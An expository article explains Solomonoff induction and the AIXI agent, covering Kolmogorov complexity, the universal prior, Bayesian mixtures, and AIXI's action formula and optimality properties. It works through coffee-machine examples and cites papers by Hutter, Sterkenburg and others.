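# AIXI and Solomonoff induction as the ideal predictor of outcomes

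## What problem do AIXI and Solomonoff induction answer?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI is the mathematical definition of an agent (a system that acts and observes) that predicts in this way and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Ray Solomonoff worked out the prediction rule between 1956 and 1964, and Marcus Hutter used it to define AIXI in 2000. No computer can carry out either one exactly, but they define perfect learning from experience, against which people can compare the imperfect learning of real machines.

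AIXI is meant to answer what the best possible agent would do with unlimited computation. Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, starts from the observation that nearly every facet of intelligence amounts to maximising some quantity, and that the designer of a general agent usually knows neither that quantity nor the agent's environment in advance. The paper considers computation time only after its first nine sections.

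With unlimited computation, a machine could solve chess by searching every line of play to the end. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that driving a car would still be hard, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. On this view, artificial intelligence lacked a definition as well as a solution, and AIXI is a proposed definition. Hutter wrote in 2000 that the theory reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he granted in the same passage that those questions are highly complicated.

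### The loop of action and percept

Hutter's agent and its environment take turns. In each step the agent performs an action, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

A new employee is using an office coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. Pressing a button is an action. What comes out is the observation, and the reward could be 1 for a drinkable coffee and 0 for anything else. The history is every action, observation and reward so far, in order: second button, hot water, 0; third button, coffee, 1; third button, nothing, 0. The environment is whatever produces the observations and rewards, including the pump, the grinder and the colleague who refills the beans on Mondays. The employee sees none of this directly and has only the history to go on.

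Many learning methods compress the past into a current "state", a summary that is supposed to hold everything relevant. Hutter instead treats the complete history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice. This keeps information that a summary could lose. For example, whether the third button works on Friday may depend on how many cups people have drawn since Monday, which a summary such as "the last press failed" would leave out.

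Only the agent has to pursue reward. Hutter's stated reason is that people will eventually be the environment, and they want to decide what counts as good.

If the agent knows the probabilities that govern its environment, decision theory already provides the solution, which is to choose the course of action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter remarks that this part is not new. The difficulty arises when the environment is unknown and the agent has to infer from the history what kind of environment it is in.

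Problems fall into two kinds in this theory. In pure prediction problems, such as forecasting a sequence or sorting pictures into categories, the agent's output has no effect on the environment. Solomonoff's rule covers these. In other problems, such as playing chess or searching for a better material, the agent's actions change what it sees next. AIXI extends the rule to those cases.

### Programs as hypotheses

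A hypothesis about the coffee machine is useful only if it predicts what will come out next, given the buttons pressed so far. A computer program can do this by taking actions as input and printing percepts as output. The hypothesis "the third button gives coffee, except on every tenth press" takes a few lines of code, and so does any rival hypothesis that someone can state precisely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the learner as an idealised scientist facing a black box with a computer inside. At the start, every program is a candidate for what the box contains. Each new percept rules out the programs that would have printed something else. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives a simpler version of the same picture, in which a hidden program generates a string of zeros and ones and the agent receives it piece by piece.

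Real coffee machines also fail at random. The theory allows for chance by letting a program use random bits, which are like coin flips. Such a program assigns probabilities to the possible percepts, so an unlikely percept counts against it without eliminating it.

This assumes that some program could generate the percepts. Hutter thinks this holds for most of what matters to humans. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Sterkenburg calls the general claim that nature is computable "a stance that is hard to evaluate", which seems right. Still, the assumption is far weaker than those statisticians routinely make, such as that the data follow a bell curve or that successive observations are independent.

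Comparing programs requires a common machine to run them on. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate every other Turing machine. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, explain that a universal machine does this with an interpreter, a string of bits placed in front of a program that makes the universal machine run the program as the other machine would. A laptop runs Python code in the same way, through a Python interpreter. One universal machine can therefore express every hypothesis of this kind, and the machine on which the theory measures program lengths is called the reference machine.

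### How complex is a string?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print it. In symbols, with $U$ for the reference machine and $\ell(p)$ for the length of program $p$,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

The instruction "print 01 half a million times" produces a million alternating binary digits, 010101 and so on, so their complexity is tiny compared with their length. If the digits instead record a million coin flips, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will print it.

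Few strings have enough pattern for a much shorter program to print them, because there are too few short programs. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n - 10$ bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

A sequence can look random without being complex. The first million binary digits of π look as patternless as coin flips, but their complexity is low because a short program computes them.

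How short a description can be also depends on what the reader already has. Ebtekar and colleagues list four descriptions of Shakespeare's *Hamlet*, each shorter than the one before. The first is the full text. The second is a compressed file, for a reader with the software to unpack it. The third is a one-line download command, for a reader with internet access. The last is the phrase "Text of Hamlet", for a reader who has memorised the play. Complexity is therefore always relative to a particular machine. Switching from one universal machine to another can raise a string's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter, which is the same for all strings. This increase hardly matters for long strings but can matter a great deal for short ones.

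### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

After a few coffees, many hypotheses will still fit the history. Bayes' rule says how to divide belief among them. Each hypothesis starts with a weight, and after every observation its weight changes according to how well it predicted what happened:

$$\text{new weight} = \frac{\text{old weight} \times \text{probability it gave to what happened}}{Z}$$

The divisor $Z$ is the sum of the top line over all hypotheses, and it makes the weights add up to one again.

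Suppose the employee has two hypotheses about the third button: it works nine times in ten, or it works half the time. Both start with weight one half. The employee presses the button three times and gets coffee each time. The probability of that run is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the first hypothesis and only 0.125 under the second, so their weights are now about 85% and 15%. To predict the fourth press, the employee averages the two forecasts by weight and gets a chance of coffee of about 84%. If the fourth press fails, the weights become about 54% and 46%, because the failure was five times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first.

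Bayes' rule doesn't determine the starting weights, and giving every possibility equal weight is useless. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a puzzle. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and so far it has mapped 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split evenly among the nineteen possible answers for 0. Someone who starts by giving every function the same weight will therefore still be guessing at random about 0, even after applying Bayes' rule correctly.

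Evolution doesn't solve this problem. In the same paper's toy model, every creature is born with one fixed rule and survives a day only if its rule gives the right answer. Natural selection then changes how common each rule is in the population, just as Bayes' rule changes the weights. If all rules are equally common at the start, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Past experience can't supply the missing preference either, because learning which preferences tend to work also requires a prior preference.

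Every predictor that beats chance starts by giving some hypotheses more weight than others. Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to shorter programs, and the universal prior defines that preference exactly. Sterkenburg notes that this proposal promises a universal method of prediction, whereas machine learning theorists and philosophers who work with Bayes' rule usually hold that no such method exists, because any starting assumptions suit some circumstances and fail in others. Much of the argument over Solomonoff induction is about whether the preference for short programs is better founded than its rivals.

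### Judging an answer as a prediction

A verifier estimates whether a proposed answer or action is correct or will turn out well. Judging an answer means predicting an observation not yet seen, such as the mark an answer key would give or the result of trying the answer. It is therefore an ordinary sequence prediction problem, where the sequence contains past answers and their verdicts, followed by a new answer whose verdict must be predicted.

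Hutter treats classification the same way, counting it among the pure prediction problems. In his example of learning from a teacher, a child is asked "what is this?" and has to complete the pair of object and name with the word "tree".

### Where the ideas came from

Solomonoff discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago, and in 1956 he attended the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) recounts an exchange there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy thought that every mathematical problem came down to finding the input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered the problem of predicting how a sequence continues as a counterexample. McCarthy replied that if a machine had printed the beginning of the sequence and then carried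 on, its continuation would surely be a reasonable guess. The discussion got stuck there. In hindsight, they had most of the idea but lacked a way to choose among the many machines that would print the same beginning.

Solomonoff's report of November 1960 proposed giving a sequence probability $2^{-n}$ if its shortest description has $n$ binary digits. A long two-part article followed in 1964. The mathematics was still rough. There are $2^n$ binary strings of length $n$, so if each has weight $2^{-n}$, the weights add up to one for every length and to infinity over all lengths. Solomonoff used an ad hoc correction to deal with this.

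The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure of complexity in 1963–64, while working on randomness and information, and it is named after him. Solomonoff had arrived at it as a by-product of his search for a good starting probability.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the theory rigorous in 1970–71. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), the English translation of his January 1971 dissertation, covers the universal prior, which it calls a universal semi-computable measure. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin came to it as a natural framework for studying randomness and found Solomonoff's informal papers hard to read. Solomonoff welcomed Levin's version, with the reservation that its probabilities can add up to less than one, and he argued for a correction for years.

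Hutter's 2000 paper combined this theory of prediction with decision theory. The name AIXI comes from the paper's notation, which uses the Greek letter ξ (xi) for the universal probability. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) credits Ockham with the preference for simple explanations and Epicurus with the advice to keep every explanation that fits. It also credits Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Richard Bellman, whose equation handles decisions that unfold over time. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* gave the full mathematical treatment in 2005, and a textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2024.

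## How does Solomonoff induction predict from the whole history?

Solomonoff induction predicts what a randomly chosen program would print next, given that the program has already printed the whole history. Coin flips determine each bit of the program, so a given short program is more likely to come up than a given long one.

### Random bits as a program

Solomonoff induction treats fair coin flips as a program that produces the data. The reference machine reads the flips as instructions, and if they happen to contain a loop or a rule, the output has a pattern. If the flips were the data themselves, all strings of the same length would be equally likely, and the past would give no hint about the future. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the assumption that the code behind the data is random, rather than the data themselves.

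The reference machine is a monotone machine. It reads its program and prints its output, both from left to right, and it cannot erase what it has printed. It may start printing before it has read the whole program, and it may print forever. This suits prediction because a history also grows at one end while its past stays fixed.

The universal prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string $x$ when a fair coin supplies every bit of the program. The chance of flipping one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so

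$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The notation $x*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The sum includes only minimal programs, which are programs where the machine needs every bit to print $x$. Without this restriction, the sum would count a five-bit program again for every longer program that begins with the same five bits. A five-bit program adds 1/32 to the sum, and each extra bit halves the contribution.

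The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then a ratio:

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}.$$

The denominator adds up all the programs that could have produced the history, and the numerator adds up those that also print $a$ next.

### An example: 010101

Suppose the history is 010101 and only three programs print it. The lengths are illustrative.

| Program | Length | Contribution to M | Next bit |
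|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 5 bits | 128/4096 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then zeros | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then ones | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 130/4096, and the programs that print 0 next account for 129/4096 of that. The probability of a 0 is therefore 129/130, or about 99.2%.

If the seventh bit is 0, the program that switches to ones drops out. "Repeat 01" then has 128/129 of the weight, and it predicts a 1 for the eighth bit. But if the seventh bit is 1, both programs that predicted 0 drop out, and the program that switches to ones goes from less than 1% of the weight to all of it.

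One surprising bit has such a drastic effect only because the example has so few programs and none of them allows for chance. The full sum also includes programs that allow for it. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which read some code and then use the bits that follow as random numbers. The simplest sampler copies the rest of its input to its output. If its code takes 6 bits, it needs 12 bits in total to print 010101, so it also contributes 1/4096. Each further bit of output uses another bit of input and halves the sampler's contribution.

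With the sampler included, two programs remain after a surprising 1. The program that switches to ones has two thirds of the weight, and the sampler, which gives each bit a probability of 1/2, has one third. The probability that the eighth bit is also a 1 is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If it is, the probability of a third 1 rises to 9/10. If the eighth bit is a 0, only the sampler remains. The full sum has infinitely many programs, and at least one of them prints any given finite string, so some program always remains.

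The preference for short programs can also produce odd-looking predictions. According to Hutter's lecture course *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the probability of a 0 after $n$ ones in a row is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability is therefore higher when $n$ has a short description. A 0 tends to be more likely after exactly a million ones than after 738,419, because "print a million ones, then a zero" is a shorter program than the equivalent for 738,419.

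### The same sum as a Bayesian mixture

The definition of $M$ mentions only programs and coin flips, but it is equivalent to Bayes' rule with particular starting weights. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give a short proof. Any program that makes the reference machine print something consists of an interpreter, which selects some monotone machine $T_i$, followed by the input for that machine. The chance that the coin flips spell out the interpreter $I(i)$ is $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$. Let $\nu_i(x)$ be the chance that $T_i$, fed with the remaining flips, prints something that begins with $x$. Multiplying the two and adding up over all machines gives

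$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\, \nu_i(x).$$

Flipping coins for a program therefore amounts to picking a probabilistic law at random and then letting that law generate the data. Each $\nu_i$ is one hypothesis, and its starting weight is the chance of flipping its interpreter. After the history $x$, its weight is

$$w_i(x) = \frac{2^{-\ell(I(i))}\, \nu_i(x)}{M(x)},$$

which is Bayes' rule again. The prediction $M(a \mid x)$ is the average of what all the hypotheses predict, using these weights.

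The hypotheses in this mixture are all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower-semicomputable" means that a program can produce rising estimates that approach the right value, though we may never know how close they are. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that any mixture of all these hypotheses with positive, lower-semicomputable weights is the $M$ of some universal machine. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the starting weights.

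A hypothesis can gain weight from one short program or from many longer ones. Many expositions count only the shortest program and give each hypothesis $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* points out that the two sets of weights can differ greatly, although the probabilities they give to strings agree up to a constant factor.

Ordinary statistical models are also part of the mixture. For any computable model that has adjustable parameters with a prior distribution over them and meets some regularity conditions, Troiani and Murfet construct a single sampler that draws the parameters at random and then generates data. Its probabilities match those of the Bayesian model to within a factor of about 5.2, however long the data are. Describing the sampler takes a fixed number of bits, so the probability $M$ assigns to the data is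 lower than the model's by at most a constant factor.

### Why some of the probability is missing

Some programs print 010101 and then stop, and others run forever without printing anything more. Both kinds contribute to $M(010101)$ but to neither of its continuations, so $M(x0) + M(x1)$ is less than $M(x)$. A probability assignment that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. For example, adding a 12-bit program "print 010101, then stop" to the original three changes the predictions to 129/131 for a 0 and 1/131 for a 1, with the remaining 1/131 assigned to neither.

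The shortfall is never zero. Wood and colleagues take any program that prints $x$ and put in front of it an instruction to stop once it has printed as many bits as $x$ has. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits plus the $K(\ell(x))$ bits needed to state the length of $x$. The missing share of the probability is therefore at least $c \cdot 2^{-K(\ell(x))}$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

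No general method can tell whether a silent program will eventually print again, so no program can list exactly the hypotheses that never fall silent. Leaving out the programs that stop or fall silent would be simpler, but they are included because all monotone machines can easily be listed together. Sterkenburg therefore calls semimeasures primarily a formal necessity. Admitting them makes it possible to list every hypothesis, and $M$ itself then belongs to the class it mixes.

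Solomonoff's 1964 article also proposed a mixture of only the computable hypotheses that never lose probability. An algorithm can approximate $M$ from below, but not this mixture. Sterkenburg objects that predicting with $M$ requires a ratio, which no algorithm can approximate from below either, and that the assumption behind the simpler mixture is more natural. The objection seems fair if one wants only an ideal and doesn't care how close it is to being computable.

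The missing probability might represent the chance that the data, or even the universe, will end. But if the end of the data matters, Sterkenburg asks, why not encode it in the sequence like everything else? Solomonoff's own correction rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to one:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{\sum_b M(xb)}.$$

In the example, this brings the probability of a 0 back to 129/130. Rescaling never changes which symbol is most probable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) describes another variant, which removes the contribution of every program with finite output.

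### Why the whole history counts

Suppose a source produces a thousand random-looking bits and then repeats them exactly. The best prediction for bit 1,001 is the first bit, but a predictor that keeps only the last hundred bits no longer has it. $M$ conditions on the entire string, so it can detect the repetition. Every program that fits the first thousand bits has to encode them. Programs that reuse the block need an extra instruction, but they outweigh the others once the number of repeated bits exceeds the length of that instruction in bits.

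Updating the weights after every bit gives the same result as conditioning on the whole string at once. But predicting the next bit requires the history as well as the current weights, because each hypothesis may base its prediction on any earlier bit.

Every hypothesis starts with positive weight, which avoids an old problem in statistics. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance of another sunrise by initially treating every possible long-run frequency of sunrises as equally likely. After 1,826,213 sunrises, or about 5,000 years, his method gives a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun won't rise tomorrow. It also gives zero probability to the claim that the sun rises every day, because a single point in a continuous range has no weight, and no number of sunrises can change that. In $M$, if 1 stands for a sunrise, "print ones forever" is a short program with positive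 weight, and its share grows as the sunrises accumulate.

Keeping every hypothesis from the start also settles how old evidence bears on a new theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein proposed general relativity, which explains it. A scientist who uses Bayes' rule has to decide what weight the theory would have had if nobody had known about the anomaly. Hutter notes that Solomonoff induction avoids this difficulty. The theory is in the mixture from the start, with a weight that depends only on its complexity, and the anomaly raises that weight when the data come in.

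The history can be limited to one observer's data, which cover only a small part of the universe. A program that reproduces these data may therefore need to describe both the laws of the universe and the observer's location in it. This makes the program longer but doesn't change the method. To include background knowledge, one can simply put it at the front of the history.

### Keeping every program or picking the shortest

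The minimum description length principle is to choose the single hypothesis that minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with its help. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, observe that machine learning usually works this way. For instance, training a neural network with a penalty for complexity is roughly a search for one such hypothesis, which then makes all the predictions.

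For the history 010101, the two methods make nearly the same prediction. "Repeat 01" predicts a 0 with certainty, and the mixture gives 0 a probability of 99.2%. The predictions differ more when many hypotheses agree and each has little weight alone.

Poland and Hutter give an example with 1,000 hypotheses of equal weight. One predicts ones forever. The other 999 predict ones up to some point and zeros from then on, and each switches at a different bit, from the first to the 999th. The true sequence is all ones. For the first bit, 999 of the 1,000 hypotheses predict a 1, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of 99.9%. A predictor that compares only the best hypothesis for each possible next bit finds one for 0 and one for 1 with equal weight, so it gives each a probability of 50%. It does the same for each of the first 999 bits. Over those bits, the probabilities it gives to 0 add up to about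 500, compared with about 6.5 for the mixture.

The same thing can happen with actual programs. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, constructs a universal machine on which predicting with the shortest program leads to $2^{64} - 2$ errors, about 18 quintillion, on a sequence of all zeros. On the same machine, the probabilities that $M$ assigns to ones add up to only about 44. The machine looks reasonable enough, since it can run any program for an ordinary machine with 64 extra bits. The shortest-program rule can also fail on noisy data. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the rule can express only certain probabilities and can never settle on, say, 40%. Hutter doesn't suggest that such failures happen with sequences found in practice.

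The mixture $M$ is the safer choice when many explanations compete, but choosing one hypothesis has an advantage in some rare cases. The convergence guarantee for $M$ holds with probability one, so it allows exceptions. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a universal prior that predicts badly on a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness for its source. The paper proposes predicting with the single computable hypothesis that best explains the data, and proves that the total squared error then stays finite on every such sequence.

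### Four principles behind the method

Peter Sunehag and Hutter wanted to justify Solomonoff induction without assuming probabilities or Bayes' rule at the outset. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, they derive it from four requirements on how a predictor behaves.

Computability requires the predictor to choose a program for the reference machine and use its output as the prediction. The predictor can still account for chance, because the mixture form shows that weighing deterministic programs is equivalent to weighing a much larger class of random processes.

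The rationality principle concerns bets on which program is producing the data. A predictor that accepts a bet must also accept it at any other stakes, and if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together. It must take any bet that cannot lose and never turn down a certain gain. Sunehag and Hutter prove that such a predictor behaves as if it assigned a probability to every program. Their proof assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero for those far down the list of programs. Without the rationality principle, a predictor could choose the same short program every time.

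A principle of indifference sets the starting probabilities. Before any data arrive, the choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on what is at stake. This amounts to treating each bit of code as a fair coin flip.

Time consistency requires that a chosen program stay chosen when a new observation agrees with it, as long as the stakes stay the same. The surviving programs therefore keep their relative weights, which is Bayes' rule. Sterkenburg mentions that the philosopher Colin Howson, who defends Bayesian reasoning, doesn't count this way of updating among its core principles.

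Indifference is the most doubtful of the four, because the probabilities it assigns depend on how one describes the possibilities. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. One code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, so that 0 means carrot, 10 apple and 11 orange. Indifference about each bit gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit one quarter. A code with a separate letter for each item gives each a probability of one third, although we know no more about the box than before.

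Sunehag and Hutter respond by taking the code from a universal machine. Any other computable code can then give an outcome at most a constant times the weight that this code gives it, and the constant is the same for all outcomes. But there are many universal machines, and the constant can be large.

Sterkenburg also questions whether indifference between zeros and ones is a reason to trust the predictions. Drawing the program bits from a biased coin gives the same family of universal priors, provided that the machine changes to match. A program's weight then depends on its particular zeros and ones as well as its length. Since the fair coin is only one of many ways to define these priors, the indifference looks more like a convenient convention.

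## How does AIXI turn predictions into actions?

AIXI predicts the rewards that each possible course of action would bring, averages them over all the programs that fit the history, and takes the first action of the best course. The programs are those of Solomonoff induction, except that they also read the agent's actions as input while they output percepts.

### The formula from the inside out

Hutter writes the action that AIXI takes in step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps as

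$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is the reference machine, and "arg max" means the action that makes the rest of the expression largest.

The innermost sum takes one possible sequence of actions and percepts up to step $m$, starting with the actual history, and adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of all programs that would print exactly those percepts if they received exactly those actions. AIXI learns because programs that contradict the history contribute to none of these sums. Each program is deterministic, but their mixture can also represent chance, as in Solomonoff induction.

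The bracket in front is the total reward from now until the end of that life. Multiplying it by the weight gives that life's contribution to the expected reward. The weights don't add up to one, but dividing them by the total weight of the programs that fit the history would scale every option equally, so it wouldn't change which action AIXI chooses.

The remaining operations work backwards from the end of the agent's life. For the last step, the formula averages over the possible percepts, which the agent can't choose, and picks the action with the highest average. It then does the same for the step before, assuming the agent will make the best choice in the last step, and so on back to the present. Averages and maxima alternate because the agent sees the percept of step $k$ before it chooses the action of step $k+1$.

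The number of possible histories of actions and percepts grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and four percepts, each step can go eight ways, so ten steps give more than a billion histories.

### An example with two actions

Suppose the office coffee machine has two buttons. Button A always gives a mediocre coffee worth 0.3. Nobody has tried button B, and only two programs fit the history. In the first, B always gives an excellent coffee worth 1, and in the second it gives nothing. The first program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the second's weight (0.2 versus 0.8).

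With one step left, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, so AIXI presses A. With two steps left, it has these options:

| Course of action | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B twice | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| One of each, fixed in advance | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| B first, then B again if it paid and A if not | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.64 |

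The last option is the best, so AIXI presses B. Its beliefs are the same as before, and B is still the worse button for a single press, but AIXI can now use the result of the first press to choose the second. If the operations were in a different order and the agent had to fix both presses in advance, it would press A twice.

An agent that knew from the start which program was true would expect 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88. AIXI expects 0.24 less because it has to use a press to find out which program is true.

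Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward, call this choice the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Many practical methods add a bonus for novelty or some random actions to make the agent explore. AIXI needs neither, because its expected reward already includes the value of information. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI therefore explores only where it expects the result to be useful. A third button that lit up a random pattern of lamps would always produce something new, but AIXI would have no reason to press it.

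### Why an action isn't evidence

The percepts that follow AIXI's actions change the weights of the programs, but the actions themselves don't. For example, pressing B doesn't in itself make AIXI consider it more likely that B gives a reward.

The probability of a history is the product of two factors. One is the probability that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) picks these actions after these percepts. The other is the probability that the environment returns these percepts after these actions. The first factor is the same for every environment, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the second factor as $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for an environment $\nu$, where $e$ stands for percepts and the double bar marks the actions as given inputs. Bayes' rule then updates the weights as before, with this factor as the probability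 that $\nu$ gave to the percepts.

A predictor that treated actions and percepts as a single string of data could mistake a correlation for an effect of the agent's actions. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so a record of their behaviour shows that umbrellas and rain are correlated. If an agent planned with such a predictor, leaving the umbrella at home would appear to make rain less likely. When actions are treated as inputs instead, the agent compares what the weather would be if it took the umbrella and if it didn't.

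Hutter also requires environments to be chronological, meaning that a percept can depend on present and earlier actions but not on later ones. This setup places the agent outside its environment, because the programs only have to produce percepts, not actions.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent's horizon is the number of steps it takes into account. Hutter illustrates its importance with a series of chess games in which each step is one move and the only reward is a 1 for winning a game. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly, even if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces. To play well, an agent needs a horizon much longer than a single game.

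A fixed lifetime $m$ is the simplest choice. For an agent without a known end, the usual solution is discounting, which multiplies the reward of step $k$ by a weight $\gamma_k$, with the weights chosen to have a finite sum. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight by the same factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9, all rewards 44 or more steps ahead together have less than 1% of the total weight. In the coffee example with an endless life, B is worth trying if the factor is above about 0.42.

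An agent that discounts geometrically looks equally far ahead at every step. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the remaining weight at step $t$ falls on the next $t$ steps, so the agent looks ten times as far ahead at step 1,000 as at step 100. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) want to allow such growing horizons because people, too, generally become less short-sighted with age.

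Moving the end point of the agent's plans as time passes is risky. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent that plans up to step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$ can perform very poorly. If each step instead keeps a fixed weight, the agent never has to revise a plan just because time has passed.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

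No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own starting weights. This is called Bayes-optimality, and it holds because Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that maximises this quantity. AIXI can still do worse than another agent in a particular environment. In the coffee example, if B gives no reward, AIXI collects 0.3 while an agent that always presses A collects 0.6. If B does give a reward, AIXI collects 2.0 and the other agent still collects 0.6. The starting weights of these two cases are 0.8 and 0.2, so AIXI's weighted loss of 0.24 is smaller than its weighted gain of 0.28.

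Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This doesn't set AIXI apart, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto-optimal when the class contains all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action at the first point where the two differ, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere.

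A more informative theorem compares the Bayes-optimal agent with an agent that knows the true environment from the start. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising in a class of environments if, in every one of them, its average reward approaches that of the informed agent. He proved that if a class has a self-optimising policy, the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

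The proof is short. Let $w_\nu$ be the starting weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu$ the expected total reward in it, with a star for the informed agent, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. Then

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\mu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^{\text{Bayes}}_\nu) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu - V^{\text{rival}}_\nu).$$

The first step holds because no agent does better than the informed agent, so the sum only adds terms that are zero or positive. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal agent has the highest weighted total. If the rival's average shortfall per step goes to zero in every environment, the right-hand side divided by the number of steps goes to zero, and so does the left. The bound is looser when the true environment's starting weight $w_\mu$ is smaller. If that weight were one in a thousand, the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall could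 be up to a thousand times the rival's weighted average.

Hutter's example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the last observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so the agent can recover from any mistake. Even a crude policy is self-optimising there. It acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps and then follows the best plan according to its estimates. In a lifetime of a million steps, about 10,000 would be random. With discounting, the result also requires a horizon that keeps growing, which rules out geometric discounting.

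AIXI's own class is much larger, and no policy is self-optimising in all of it. For example, the class includes an environment where pressing A first leads to a reward of 1 forever and pressing B first leads to 0 forever, and another where the buttons are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists self-optimisation among AIXI's properties, but the theorem applies only to variants of AIXI whose mixture covers a class in which some policy is self-optimising.

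### AIXI learns only about the actions it takes

AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own behaviour. If the true environment is in the mixture, its estimate of the reward its policy will bring converges to the true value with probability one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that this holds only for the policy the agent actually follows. Its estimates for actions it doesn't take can stay wrong forever.

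A small change to the coffee example shows how. Suppose the agent lives forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and the program in which B gives a reward of 1 has a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.2. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, pressing A forever is worth 0.3. Trying B first is worth 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.299, so AIXI presses A. The coffee gives a reward of 0.3, as both programs predicted, so the weights don't change and AIXI faces the same decision again. It will press A forever, even if B would in fact give a reward of 1. In that case it misses more than two thirds of the available reward, although all its predictions about the coffee it gets are correct.

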